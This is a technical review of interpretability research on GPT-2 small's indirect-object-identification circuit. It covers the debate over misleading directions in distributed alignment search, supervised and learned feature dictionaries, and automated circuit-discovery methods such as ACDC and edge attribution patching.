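The fifth premise is necessary because the distinction between a carrier and a dormant direction depends on the choice of coordinates. Makelov and colleagues show this by rotating the hidden layer of the three-unit network so that the misleading direction becomes the first axis. The same network then computes

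$$y = \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{x}{\sqrt{2}} \;+\; 0\cdot\left(-\sqrt{\tfrac{3}{2}}\,x\right) \;+\; \sqrt{3}\cdot 0 = x$$

Now the "misleading" direction carries the value, the second axis is disconnected and the third is dormant. Nothing in the three-unit network gives a reason to prefer one set of axes over the other. In GPT-2 small, the equivalent rotation would have to mix an MLP's hidden activations with the residual stream that bypasses it. These are physically separate parts of the computation, with different inputs and weights, which is a reason to prefer the original coordinates.

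### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu and colleagues, several of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They argue that these directions reflect how networks distribute information, and that a good method should find them. In their reply, they challenge the test, the strength of the result and the idea that there is only one correct account.

They first apply the test that splits a direction into two parts to the three-unit network. The test rejects even the third unit, which everyone agrees is the real carrier. The direction $(0,0,1)$ has a nullspace part of $(0,-0.4,0.8)$ and a remainder of $(0,0.4,0.2)$. Patching from 5 into 1 along the whole direction gives 5, but patching with the remainder gives only 1.8, so most of the effect disappears, as it did in the layer-8 MLP.

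The example's general point is sound. A network's inputs produce activations in only part of the available space, and there is no reason for this part to be orthogonal to the nullspace of the next matrix. A genuine representation can therefore have a large component that does not affect later computation, so having such a component does not by itself show that a direction is misleading.

The example itself is less conclusive, because the figure of 1.8 depends on leaving the remainder at its original length of about 0.45. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales each part to length 1 and state that this would make the loss larger, but rescaling removes the loss. The remainder becomes $(0,2,1)/\sqrt{5}$, the projections differ by $4/\sqrt{5}$, and the output rises by $4/\sqrt{5}\times\sqrt{5} = 4$, giving the full 5.

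However, the misleading direction also gives 5 when its remainder is rescaled, because the network has a single output and only one direction can affect it. Without rescaling, the misleading direction gives 2.6, which is better than the real carrier's 1.8. So the splitting test fails to identify the carrier in this network with or without rescaling. This failure does not apply to the layer-8 MLP, which has up to 768 directions that can affect its output. The random weights and the full MLP patch don't depend on the split.

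Wu and colleagues also argue that an interchange accuracy of 4.2% is very low for a model that solves 91.6% of the prompts. They report about 85% in a study of a larger model on a different task. They conclude that DAS found no relevant structure in the MLP. A researcher who relied on interchange accuracy would not have been misled by a result this low. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they again got about 4% for the hidden activations, and 0% at the MLP's input and output in every layer.

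Both sides therefore agree that the layer-8 MLP does not carry the position variable. Makelov and colleagues regard the FLDD of 46.7% as a false positive, and Wu and colleagues regard the accuracy of 4.2% as a correct negative. The 0% accuracy that Wu and colleagues report at the MLP's output also fits the account of the illusion, since $W_{\text{out}}$ removes the variation that the misleading direction depends on. However, a drop from 4% to 0% is too small to prove much.

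Wu and colleagues also warn against inferring causes from how activations are distributed. The projections on the nullspace part separate the two name orders more clearly than those on the other part, but strongly correlated activations may have no causal role. The warning is fair for that piece of evidence, but the causal claim here comes from the patches, and the correlation only explains their results.

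Their strongest criticism of the experiments concerns a second task, in which Makelov and colleagues made the larger GPT-2 XL recall a wrong fact, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. They trained a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on that same pair. Such a direction supports only the account "return the answer from the other prompt", and it may not work for any other fact. This is a serious weakness in the evidence that the illusion is common. It does not affect the result for the IOI direction, which they tested on unseen sentences.

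Finally, Wu and colleagues argue that a network can have several correct descriptions. Rotating only the first two units of the example turns its computation into

$$y = x - x + x$$

The network now copies its input twice and cancels one copy. Patching the first term gives $x' - x + x = x'$, and so does patching the third, so interventions on one variable cannot single out either term as the copy. The other side concedes the same pair of cancelling subspaces but draws the opposite conclusion. Wu and colleagues suggest that aligning more of the hidden units would rule out some descriptions, although several may remain in a complex model.

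The bypass better explains how the model normally sends name order to the name movers. The description with two cancelling copies is mathematically possible, but it gives a random MLP the same role as a trained one. The reply does narrow the criticism of DAS, because the method found a direction that does what its training objective required. The mistake would be to conclude that the model normally uses that direction.

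### How far alignment can prove anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) extend the worry about multiple descriptions in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, where the map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables can be arbitrarily complex. They prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, such a map can match any neural network to any algorithm, so a perfect match would reveal nothing about the network.

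DAS avoids this extreme because it allows only rotations, which are linear. But Sutter and colleagues point out that linearity is an assumption about how models store information, not part of the definition of a causal match. Without that assumption, researchers have no principled way to trade the map's complexity against its accuracy. Assuming linearity is not enough to rule out misleading results either, since the misleading direction is linear and one-dimensional.

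*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows why patched activations are often unlike those the model produces by itself. Suppose the natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the point $(r,0)$ and the second from $(0,r)$ produces $(r,r)$, which is outside the disc because it lies $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre. The researchers also measured such departures in practice, including with Boundless DAS in a 7-billion-parameter model.

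They distinguish harmless departures, which do not affect later computation, from pernicious ones, which activate a pathway that is inactive on natural inputs. The three-unit network has an example of each. Its natural activations all have the form $(x,0,x)$, so even the sound patch to $(1,0,5)$ produces an unnatural state, but the departure is in a unit that does not affect the output. The misleading patch to $(3,2,1)$ activates the second unit, which is zero on every input, and that unit causes the entire change in the output. By the original definition, a dormant direction does not vary across inputs, so moving activations along it always takes them outside the natural distribution.

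Whether a departure from natural activations does harm depends on the claim. The misleading patch is as good as the other for controlling the output, and is harmful only to a claim about which unit carries the value. The same study adds a penalty to DAS training that pulls patched activations towards natural ones, and reports smaller departures with no loss of accuracy. The study, which shares an author with the reply, cautions that smaller departures do not rule out an active hidden pathway.

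Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small and three larger models. In each configuration, they added 24 units that read from the input to a later MLP. Each unit had a threshold just above the highest value any benchmark prompt produced, so the additions changed nothing on those prompts. After an intervention, they could switch the pathways off to see whether the answer depended on them.

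They trained DAS in the residual stream on two simple tasks, choosing between "he" and "she" and making a verb agree with its subject. On the pronoun task in GPT-2 small, DAS succeeded on 87–91% of prompts when the planted pathways drove individual units outside their normal range. The pathways supplied more than half of the decision in 90–95% of these successes. On verb agreement, where the model's own signal is strong, that share was at most about 7%, so the optimiser apparently uses whichever route is easier.

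These experiments weaken the argument that low accuracy would have shown that the layer-8 direction was misleading, because DAS reached high interchange accuracy through a pathway that the unmodified model does not have. But the pathways were artificial, so the percentages describe what DAS does when a shortcut exists and don't measure how often one exists.

Liu and Chen also found that the size of the departure from natural activations is a poor warning sign. On the pronoun task, successes that depended on a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine successes did. Their alternative is to force later MLP neurons back into the range they normally have when the model gives the same answer, and measure how much of the decision disappears. Penalizing unusual downstream activity during DAS training reduced the share of successes that depended on planted pathways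 from almost all to under 5% on the pronoun task in GPT-2 small. But when they barred DAS from the directions that carry the genuine signal, 92–100% of its remaining successes still depended on planted pathways.

They then applied the downstream test to unmodified models, with IOI as a third task. In GPT-2 small, only 0.3% of successful DAS interventions on IOI depended heavily on neurons outside their normal range. When they excluded the direction DAS had already found and the four largest principal components of the activations, DAS still succeeded on 12.3% of prompts on average, and none of those 210 successes failed the test. It never succeeded when they excluded the 32 largest components. The genuine signal therefore seems to extend beyond a few dominant directions, and the search found no dormant alternative after that signal was removed.

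The result is reassuring about interventions in the residual stream, but the test has two limitations. In models with planted pathways, it caught 80–90% of the interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism in GPT-2 small when single neurons left their range, but at most 1.5% when only the combination of neurons was unusual. It also constrains only MLP neurons at the final position, so it doesn't cover the name movers, which are attention heads.

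Liu and Chen's result also doesn't contradict the finding in the layer-8 MLP, because they did not intervene on hidden activations there. Their test might well miss that illusion. The patched MLP writes something close to the normal name-order signal, so neurons in later layers could stay within their usual range even though the signal came from the wrong place.

### What the misleading direction implies about the pathway

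The misleading patch can work only if a real signal passes around the MLP. Its disconnected part varies with name order because the MLP's input at END contains that information. Its dormant part can change the answer because later components respond to name-order information, which the patched MLP output imitates. The random MLP experiment shows this clearly, since any meaningful signal there must come from the rest of the model.

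This indirectly supports the S-inhibition account, but it doesn't identify the heads involved. Any component that writes name order at END before the layer-8 MLP could supply the variation, and any later component could respond to the imitation.

Wang and colleagues' path patching counts any contribution through the layer-8 MLP as part of the direct paths. The full MLP patch gives that MLP an FLDD of −8%, which suggests that it does not help pass on name order and may slightly oppose it. If so, the signal from heads 8.6 and 8.10 to the name movers in layer 9 must travel through the residual stream itself, because no other MLP lies between them. Heads 7.3 and 7.9 could still act partly through the layer-7 MLP, and the query of head 10.0 could depend on the layer-9 MLP.

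Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS in the residual stream, where no earlier component at the same position can bypass the patch. This rules out the illusion they found, but DAS can still use other wrong pathways. Liu and Chen planted pathways downstream of the residual stream sites they patched, and DAS used them. The residual-stream direction for name order is therefore credible mainly because the S-inhibition heads write to it on ordinary IOI prompts and the name movers' weights respond to it.

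## Supervised and learned feature dictionaries

The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues found encodes one variable, the order of the names. The S-inhibition heads also write a token signal, so a fuller description has to split their output into several parts. A feature dictionary does this by approximating an activation as a sum of vectors, each with its own meaning. Researchers have built dictionaries for the IOI task from labels chosen in advance, and have also trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find the vectors without labels. The labelled vectors show which signals reach a name mover's query, and the learned features have raised new doubts about what the position signal encodes.

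### Building a dictionary from labels

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda give every prompt three labels: the IO name, the S name and the position, which is either ABB or BAB. For one location in the model, such as the output of head 8.10 at END, they compute a vector for each value of each label. The vector for "John" as the subject is the average activation over prompts with that subject, minus the average over all prompts:

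$$u_{\text{S=John}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{S=John}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

The reconstruction $\hat a$ of an activation is the overall average plus one vector for each label:

$$\hat a = \mathbb{E}[a] + u_{\text{IO}} + u_{\text{S}} + u_{\text{Pos}}$$

To edit an attribute, the experimenter subtracts the vector for the old value and adds the vector for the new one:

$$a_{\text{edited}} = a - u_{\text{Pos=ABB}} + u_{\text{Pos=BAB}}$$

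The prompts use 216 names, so each location has up to 216 vectors for IO, 216 for S and 2 for position. Makelov and colleagues computed these vectors from 20,000 prompts, for the queries, keys, values and outputs of all 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit.

Suppose a head's output consisted of only two numbers and did not depend on the IO name. The table gives its average output for two subjects.

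| | S is "John" | S is "Paul" |
|---|---|---|
| ABB | (5, 3) | (5, 1) |
| BAB | (−1, 3) | (−1, 1) |

The overall average is (2, 2) and the average of the ABB row is (5, 2), so the position vector for ABB is (3, 0). The vector for BAB is (−3, 0), and the vectors for "John" and "Paul" are (0, 1) and (0, −1). On one ABB prompt about John, the head might output (5.4, 3.1). Changing the position to BAB gives (5.4, 3.1) − (3, 0) + (−3, 0) = (−0.6, 3.1). The second number, which encodes the name, doesn't change, and the edited output keeps the prompt's small deviations from the average.

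A second way to build the dictionary is to fit all the vectors together by least squares. Makelov and colleagues recommend this in general, but simple averages work well for IOI because the three labels vary independently in their data. With averages, if no linear classifier could predict a label from the activation, the vectors for that label shrink to zero as the number of prompts grows, so adding an irrelevant label does little harm.

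### Testing the labelled vectors

Makelov and colleagues tested approximation, control and interpretability. For approximation, they replaced the activations of a whole group of heads with their reconstructions and measured how much of the normal logit difference, about 3.3, remained. They also ran the opposite test, in which they kept only what the reconstruction misses:

$$a \leftarrow \mathbb{E}[a] + (a - \hat a)$$

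If the reconstruction contains everything needed for the task, this should hurt task performance as much as mean ablation does. They judge the dictionaries successful on both tests.

The control test compares an edit with a real substitution. To change the position at the S-inhibition outputs, for example, they edited the heads' outputs in one run, and in another replaced them with the outputs from a prompt with the same names in the opposite order. They then counted how often the model predicted the same next word in both runs. Across the groups of heads they edited, including the S-inhibition outputs and the name mover queries, the two runs agreed on more than 80% of prompts.

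This figure should be compared with a baseline, because an edit that did nothing would also match the substitution whenever the substitution left the answer unchanged. For position, the baseline is probably well below 80%. In their earlier study, patching everything at END after layer 8 from a prompt with the opposite name order made the model choose S on 55% of prompts. If substituting the S-inhibition outputs has a similar effect, the baseline would be at most about 45%.

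For the S name, the baseline is often so high that the test can't show much. This fits Wang and colleagues' swap, where a random token signal weakened the preference for the right name without reversing it. The IO name is a useful attribute to edit at the name movers' outputs, which carry the name to the logits. According to the circuit account, the S-inhibition outputs should not contain it. The control test is therefore good evidence that the position signal can be edited separately at the S-inhibition outputs and in the name movers' queries, but it is weaker evidence about the token signal.

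### From the S-inhibition heads to one query

The interpretability test bears more directly on the pathway. Replacing both the query and the key with their reconstructions turns an attention score into a sum over pairs of vectors:

$$\frac{q\cdot k}{8} \approx \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i,j} u^{\text{query}}_i \cdot u^{\text{key}}_j$$

Here $i$ and $j$ run over the average, IO, S and position. Makelov and colleagues worked out these terms for name mover 10.0. Apart from terms involving the averages, most were close to zero and three kinds were not:

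- The S name in the query interacts with the S name in the key at S1.
- Position in the query interacts with position in the keys at both names.
- The IO name in the query interacts with the IO name in the key at IO, and lowers the score there.

Wang and colleagues' account predicts the first two. The third was new and is absent in heads 9.6 and 9.9. Head 10.0 avoids both names, which makes the two token effects work against each other, so according to Makelov and colleagues the head effectively relies on position to tell the names apart.

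They then traced the parts of 10.0's query back to earlier heads. If the layer normalisation's scaling factor stays at its average, each labelled vector in an earlier head's output contributes separately and directly to the query. The S-inhibition heads contributed position and the S name but no significant information about the IO name. Heads 9.6 and 9.9 contributed the IO name but not position or the S name. Apparently, head 10.0 attends less to "Mary" once the layer-9 name movers have copied that name to END.

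The decomposition measures the position and token signals separately on this direct route, which neither Wang and colleagues' path patching nor their signal swap did. However, it covers only the four edges into head 10.0 and leaves out anything the S-inhibition heads send through MLPs. It is also a calculation from activations and weights, not an intervention.

The result also partly answers whether "inhibition" is the right word. The S name in 10.0's query lowers the score on the same name, so the term fits the token signal. The method cannot show whether it fits the position signal, because the two position vectors are deviations from an average over both name orders. The scores on S1 and IO are therefore lower and higher only relative to that average.

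### Dictionaries learned without labels

An SAE has to find its own vectors. It computes a list of feature activations $f$, most of them zero, and rebuilds the model's activation from them:

$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty $\lambda\lVert f\rVert_1$ on the sum of the feature activations, which keeps most features inactive. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one dictionary vector.

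The features in a learned dictionary have no labels such as "BAB", so for each prompt, Makelov and colleagues searched for a small number of features to remove or add that would bring the activation as close as possible to the one from the counterfactual prompt. Their first results, from May 2024, were discouraging, but the 2025 conference version reports much better results with newer kinds of SAE.

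| Dictionary | Training data | Editing IOI attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Labelled IOI prompts | Over 80% agreement after exchanging one vector |
| Standard SAE | IOI prompts | Can edit position, but less well than the supervised dictionary, even with up to 6 features |
| Gated and top-K SAEs | IOI prompts | Competitive with the supervised dictionary after changing 2 features |
| Standard SAE | Web text | Often needs 32 or more features for a noticeable effect |

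Gated and top-K SAEs differ from standard SAEs in how they determine which features are active. A top-K SAE keeps only the $K$ largest feature activations, and the conference version of the paper sets $K$ to 3 to match the supervised dictionary's three labels. Makelov and colleagues also changed how they selected among trained SAEs for this test, which may account for part of the improvement.

Counting changed features is not enough to show that an SAE separates the attributes, because an SAE could have one feature for every combination of IO name, S name and position, and exchanging that feature would overwrite all three. Makelov and colleagues therefore measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removes. Edits with web-text SAEs removed far more than supervised edits did, at times nearly the whole reconstruction. The web-text SAEs also gave no better control than SAEs trained on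 IOI prompts with their dictionary vectors frozen at random values. Failing to find the S-inhibition signal among a standard web-text SAE's features would therefore be weak evidence that the signal is absent.

The query of head 10.0 shows how an SAE can miss a signal that matters. Removing either the IO-name or the S-name vectors from this query changes the logit difference by about 0.5. SAEs trained on it learned a feature for almost every IO name but for at most 22 S names, across a wide range of training settings. The IO vectors are slightly longer than the S vectors, and Makelov and colleagues suspected that the longer vectors keep SAEs from learning features for the shorter ones. The more of the IO vectors they subtracted from the activations before training, the more S features the SAEs learned. A toy model with random vectors of two lengths showed a similar effect.

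The SAEs had the opposite problem with position, splitting this two-valued attribute into ten or more features, each active on a different subset of prompts with no clear meaning. SAEs trained with other random seeds or other data produced similar splits more often than expected by chance, so the splitting is not just noise. In a toy model with two clusters of activations, an SAE with many features achieved a lower training loss than one with a single feature per cluster. The number of position features in an SAE is therefore a poor guide to the number of position signals in the model.

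### A reading based on the word "and"

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, used learned features to form a hypothesis about position, then tested the hypothesis without using those features. They trained one SAE for each attention layer of GPT-2 small on the concatenated outputs of the layer's 12 heads. A feature can therefore span several heads, and the norm of its segment for each head indicates how strongly that head writes it.

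They began with layer 5, which contains three of the four induction heads. They zeroed one feature at a time and recorded the change in the logit difference. Three features stood out, all active on repeated words that had earlier appeared right before or after "and". This suggested that the position signal records whether the repeated name came before or after "and".

To test the idea, they replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at S2 with the outputs from altered prompts. The first set of prompts changed three things at once:

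1. Random names replaced the original ones, which removes the token signal.
2. Filler text at the start moved every name to a later absolute position.
3. Filler text between S1 and S2 increased the distance between them.

The repeated name stayed on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, on a scale where 0% is the result of setting these outputs to zero. The second set of prompts only replaced "and" with "alongside", and the model kept 43%.

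These are among the most informative experiments on the content of the signal, but they intervene one step before the S-inhibition heads. The result probably carries over, because Wang and colleagues found that the position signal comes mostly from the duplicate token and induction heads, and all four induction heads are in layers 5 and 6. However, the duplicate token heads are in layers 0 and 3, and in both experiments they still wrote their original output at S2. If one of them passes on a distance, neither experiment would have removed it. Head 3.0 is the most likely candidate, because the SAE features in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* include position features for it and almost none for the duplicate token heads in layer 0.

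The analysis would also be harder to repeat on the S-inhibition outputs. Reconstructions from the SAE for attention layer 8, which contains heads 8.6 and 8.10, preserve 76% of the model's performance on ordinary text, and Kissane and colleagues could interpret only 60% of the 30 features they sampled there. Both figures are the lowest among GPT-2 small's 12 attention layers.

### Different features for the two name orders

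Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, traced learned features through the whole model. They replaced each MLP with a transcoder, a network like an SAE that predicts the MLP's output from its input using a few active features. With attention patterns held fixed, this makes every connection between features linear. Working backwards from the output, they scored each feature by its activation times its gradient and dropped low-scoring features as they went, so that dropped features could not add to the scores of earlier ones. They then analyzed the attention scores in a similar way, expanding them into pairs of features. Transformer Circuits Thread, an online journal, describes this kind of expansion as a general method.

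They applied this to one ABB prompt and one BAB prompt, both with the answer "Mary". They found largely the same heads as Wang and colleagues, but the features for the two name orders were completely different.

In the BAB prompt, "When John and Mary went to the store, John …", the name "Mary" follows "and" and activates a feature labeled "Consecutive Entity". The first "John" is followed by "and", so induction heads at the second "John" pick up information about "and". Association features at END copy that information, and the name movers then attend to the name after "and".

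In the ABB prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John …", "Mary" activates a Centered Entity feature, which marks the first appearance of a seemingly important name or object. The token after the first "John" carries the information that two names joined by "and" came before it. Induction heads pass this information to the second "John", and association features at END then direct the name movers to the Centered Entity.

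This account differs from Wang and colleagues' in emphasis, because here the query mostly directs attention towards IO instead of away from S1. Either mechanism can produce the same attention pattern. Ge and colleagues do describe some suppression in the ABB prompt, where the repeated "John" weakens the feature that would direct the name movers to the name after "and".

The association features correspond to heads 7.3, 7.6 and 8.10. Wang and colleagues' list has 7.9 and 8.6 in place of 7.6. The evidence favours the original list. Within Wang and colleagues' circuit, restoring 7.9 or 8.6 alone recovered about twice as much of the logit difference as restoring 7.3, which is on both lists. In the DAS study, the original four were the only heads whose output along the position direction changed with name order. Ge and colleagues' list comes from attribution on two prompts, and they warn that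 their analysis may not generalise to other inputs.

Head 7.6 may still do something useful for the task. Features that help the name movers attend to names in general could raise the logit of "Mary" and so score highly in an attribution to it. They would matter less for the logit difference, because they would also raise the logit of "John". Patching the path from 7.6 to the name movers' queries, using prompts that differ only in name order, would show whether 7.6 belongs with the other four heads.

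More recent SAE work on the task has not tested the link from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) examines GPT-2 small's failures on IOI with SAEs for the residual stream. The widely used set for this model has 24,576 features per layer. Finding a residual-stream feature at END would not by itself identify the heads that wrote it. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) applies the same set to DistilGPT-2, a compressed model with only six layers. GPT-2 small's S-inhibition heads and name movers are all beyond its sixth layer.

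### Three readings of the position signal

The position signal could encode the distance from S2 back to S1, whether the repeated name came first or second, or whether it stood before or after "and". The next table shows which of these each experiment changed.

| Change to the source prompt | Distance | Order | Side of "and" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names exchanged in the opening clause | Changes | Changes | Changes | Position signal inverts |
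| Text added before the names | Same | Same | Same | Logit difference 3.57 instead of 3.56 |
| Random names, text added before the names and between S1 and S2 | Changes | Same | Same | 93% kept |
| "and" replaced by "alongside" | Same | Same | Disrupted | 43% kept |

The first two rows come from Wang and colleagues' patches to the S-inhibition heads, and the others come from Kissane and colleagues' patches one step earlier. Only the last two rows distinguish between the readings.

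The third row is strong evidence that the signal does not encode distance, at least for the part that comes from the induction heads. If these heads had encoded how far back S1 was, the altered prompts would have given a wrong distance and the logit difference should have fallen. The fourth row shows that the measure can fall when a patch disturbs the signal, so the 93% is not just due to an insensitive test.

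It is less clear whether the signal is about name order or about "and". Kissane and colleagues argue that the drop to 43% refutes the order reading, since "alongside" leaves the first name first. But the experiment shows only that the signal depends on "and". The model might use "and" as a cue that two names form a pair and then encode which of the two is repeated. Removing the cue would therefore damage the signal under either reading.

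The remaining 43% is also hard to interpret. It might come from a second code for order, from information that a name is repeated at all, or from the similarity between "alongside" and "and". But the figure rules out the simplest explanation based on order, that the heads count names and ignore the words between them.

Ge and colleagues' features suggest how "and" could enter the signal. In BAB prompts it is the token right after S1, where the induction heads attend, so replacing it changes what they copy. Their account also shows why the name movers' keys could not mark both names by their position relative to "and". GPT-2 small processes text from left to right, so the key at the second name can encode that "and" came before it, but the key at the first name cannot encode that "and" will follow. A query that selects the first name has to match something else, such as being the first prominent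 name. The description "before or after 'and'" may therefore fit what the induction heads write at S2 better than what the name movers compare with their keys.

A list of three names would help distinguish whether the S-inhibition output encodes the order of the names or their position relative to "and". In "Mary, John and Anna went to the store", John is the second name but comes before "and". When a later clause repeats "John", the output at END should resemble the output for a second name if it encodes order, or for a name before "and" if it encodes position relative to "and". Researchers could measure this along the known position direction even if the prompt has more than one right answer.

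*MIB* still defines the signal as first or second. This is harmless in its templates if they always join the names with "and", but a model of the mechanism that relied on order alone would make the wrong prediction for "alongside".

### What a labelled dictionary cannot find

The supervised method could not have discovered the role of "and". In all three of Makelov and colleagues' templates, only "and" separates the two names. Every ABB prompt therefore has the repeated name second, after "and", and two tokens closer to S2 than in the BAB version. The labels "second", "after 'and'" and "nearer" all pick out the same prompts and so give the same average vector. High agreement in the control test supports all three descriptions equally.

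Adding the rival labels to the dictionary would not help. In the worked example, suppose one label records order and another records the side of "and". Averaging gives both the vector (3, 0) for ABB prompts. The reconstruction for John is then (2, 2) + (3, 0) + (3, 0) + (0, 1) = (8, 3), but the true average is (5, 3). Regression would avoid the double counting by dividing the 3 between the labels, but any division that adds up to 3 fits equally well. Only prompts in which the labels disagree, such as lists of three names, can determine the correct division.

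A two-valued label also limits how many vectors the method can find. When half of the prompts are ABB, the two position vectors are exact opposites, because their average must be zero. Suppose that the model really uses one feature $f_1$ for ABB prompts and an unrelated feature $f_2$ for BAB prompts, as Ge and colleagues suggest. Averaging would still give

$$u_{\text{Pos=ABB}} = \frac{f_1 - f_2}{2}, \qquad u_{\text{Pos=BAB}} = \frac{f_2 - f_1}{2}$$

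A single direction that reverses the answer, such as the one found with DAS, is therefore compatible with two quite different features.

The method can, however, reject some labels. Makelov and colleagues tried describing each prompt by its first, second and third names. These labels contain all the information in the original three (IO, S and position), since the names in order determine which one is repeated, but the reconstructions were poor. This is probably because a sum with one vector for each name has no term for whether two of the names are the same. Success with IO, S and position is therefore evidence that the heads represent the result of the comparison and not just the names being compared.

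They also tested whether name and position interact in a way that a simple sum would not capture. Suppose the second numbers in the BAB row of the worked example were exchanged, so that "John" gave 3 in ABB prompts and 1 in BAB prompts, and "Paul" the reverse. Both names would average 2, so their vectors would be zero and the dictionary would lose the signal, which a separate vector for each pair of name and position would capture. In GPT-2 small, this more flexible dictionary gave almost the same reconstructions as the simpler one. Its vectors behaved largely like a name vector plus half of a position vector, so there is no sign of an important interaction.

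The reconstruction leaves out anything without a label, unless it varies together with a label. The gender usually associated with a name varies with the name, so the name vectors include it. The web-text SAEs had many gender features in head 7.3 and few in any other head, a difference that a dictionary with only IO, S and position would not show. The object in the sentence has no vector, although the study of model errors found that it affects the choice of name partly through the S-inhibition heads. Replacing its effect with an average does little harm when success is measured by the mean logit difference, because the model prefers the correct name on more than 99% of prompts anyway. It could matter a great deal on the few prompts where the model prefers the wrong name.

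## Automated searches for the circuit's edges

An automated circuit search scores every edge in the model by one rule, whereas path patching tests only the connections a researcher thinks to patch, and a labelled dictionary can find only what its labels describe. If such a search kept the edges from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries, that would support the wiring claim without relying on Wang and colleagues' judgement about where to look. Most papers on these searches report a less specific result, the share of the whole hand-made circuit that the search recovers.

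The search space follows from the architecture. Before layer $l$, the residual stream contains the embedding and the outputs of 13 components per layer, so every query, key or value input in that layer has $13l+1$ incoming edges. The layer's MLP also receives the output of its 12 heads, and the logits receive everything:

$$3\cdot 12\sum_{l=0}^{11}(13l+1)+\sum_{l=0}^{11}(13l+13)+157 = 31{,}320+1{,}014+157 = 32{,}491$$

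The queries of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 each have 118 incoming edges, and the query of 10.0 has 131. Wang and colleagues' hypothesis includes 12 of these 367 edges.

### Removing edges one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC, which automates the procedure that researchers had been following by hand:

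1. Start with the complete graph, and store the activations from corrupted prompts (ABC prompts for IOI).
2. Visit the components in order, from the output back to the input.
3. For each edge into the current component, replace the signal on that edge with its corrupted value, and measure the KL divergence between the resulting output and the full model's.
4. If the divergence has risen by less than a threshold $\tau$, delete the edge permanently. Otherwise restore it.

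A high threshold gives a small circuit. With $\tau = 0.0575$, ACDC found a nine-head circuit for IOI, with all nine heads among the 26 in Wang and colleagues' circuit. The nine include S-inhibition heads and name movers but no negative name movers, and Conmy and colleagues consider them sufficient for the task. One appendix passage lists previous token heads among the nine, but another lists them as missing.

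This run cannot confirm the query edges. To save time, Conmy and colleagues gave each head a single input instead of separate queries, keys and values, and they did not separate token positions. An edge from 8.10 to 9.9 could therefore carry either the S-inhibition signal at END into the query or whatever 8.10 writes at S2 into a key.

With a much lower threshold of 0.00398, ACDC kept 443 of 32,923 edges. The full graph has 432 more edges than the count above, one for each query, key and value input, so it does separate these inputs. The larger circuit includes the previous token heads, the negative name movers and several heads that Wang and colleagues did not describe, such as 9.2 and 11.11. Conmy and colleagues discuss which heads it contains but not how many of the twelve edges it keeps. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) says ACDC rediscovered the complete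 IOI circuit, which overstates both results.

ACDC applies its threshold to each edge separately, so small losses can add up. At a threshold of 0.0575, it could in principle delete all twelve edges even if this raised the divergence by almost 0.69. By comparison, the divergence between the entire hand-made circuit and the full model is 0.44. A threshold of 0.00398 lowers the limit for twelve deletions to about 0.05, which is much safer, but the search then keeps many more edges of uncertain importance.

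Redundancy causes a different error. Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer in which either of two heads can produce the output alone. ACDC deleted the first head it tested, because the second could replace it, and then had to keep the second. This should not be a serious problem for the S-inhibition heads, whose contributions to the circuit's logit difference are roughly additive. It could matter for the name movers, which have backups. If the search discards a name mover, it also loses the edges into that head's query. ACDC tests edges from later layers first, so it can discard backup heads in layers 10 and 11 while the layer-9 name movers are still in place. That order should favour keeping 9.6 and 9.9 over 10.0.

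The results also depend on the metric. KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the circuit's output equals the model's. The logit difference has no such limit, so a search that maximises it will discard the negative name movers, and in Conmy and colleagues' experiments it did not find them at any threshold. Some small circuits reached logit differences above 15, about four times the full model's. When the target is instead the model's own logit difference, the same edge can look harmful if the partial circuit overshoots and helpful if it falls short. In one modified run, the partial circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0.

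### Estimating every edge from one gradient

ACDC needs a forward pass for every edge it tests, and some of the larger runs took several hours. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the interventions with a linear estimate. Let $z_u$ be the output of component $u$ on the normal prompt, $z'_u$ its output on the corrupted one, and $L$ the logit difference. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores the edge from $u$ to an input $v$ as

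$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\,\nabla_v L$$

where $\nabla_v L$ is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to $v$. The input to $v$ is a sum of earlier outputs, so all edges into $v$ share this gradient. For the query of 9.9, a single gradient and 118 dot products give the scores of all 118 incoming edges. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough for the whole model. The search then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

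EAP matched the hand-made circuits better than ACDC did on average across IOI and two other tasks. Syed and colleagues draw the IOI circuit that remains at a threshold of 0.077, but measure only its overall overlap with Wang and colleagues' circuit. They report that only six edges outside that circuit have scores beyond ±0.25.

Syed and colleagues also grouped the IOI edges by the head they start from. Edges from name movers mostly have negative scores, because corrupting them lowers the logit difference, while edges from negative name movers mostly have positive scores. The scores of edges from S-inhibition heads are centred on zero.

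That could mean the estimate misses these edges, but there are more ordinary explanations. An S-inhibition head helps both the name movers and the negative name movers find IO, so its edges to the two groups should have opposite signs. The head also has many edges to components that hardly respond. The analysis combines all receivers, so it gives no separate score for the twelve query edges.

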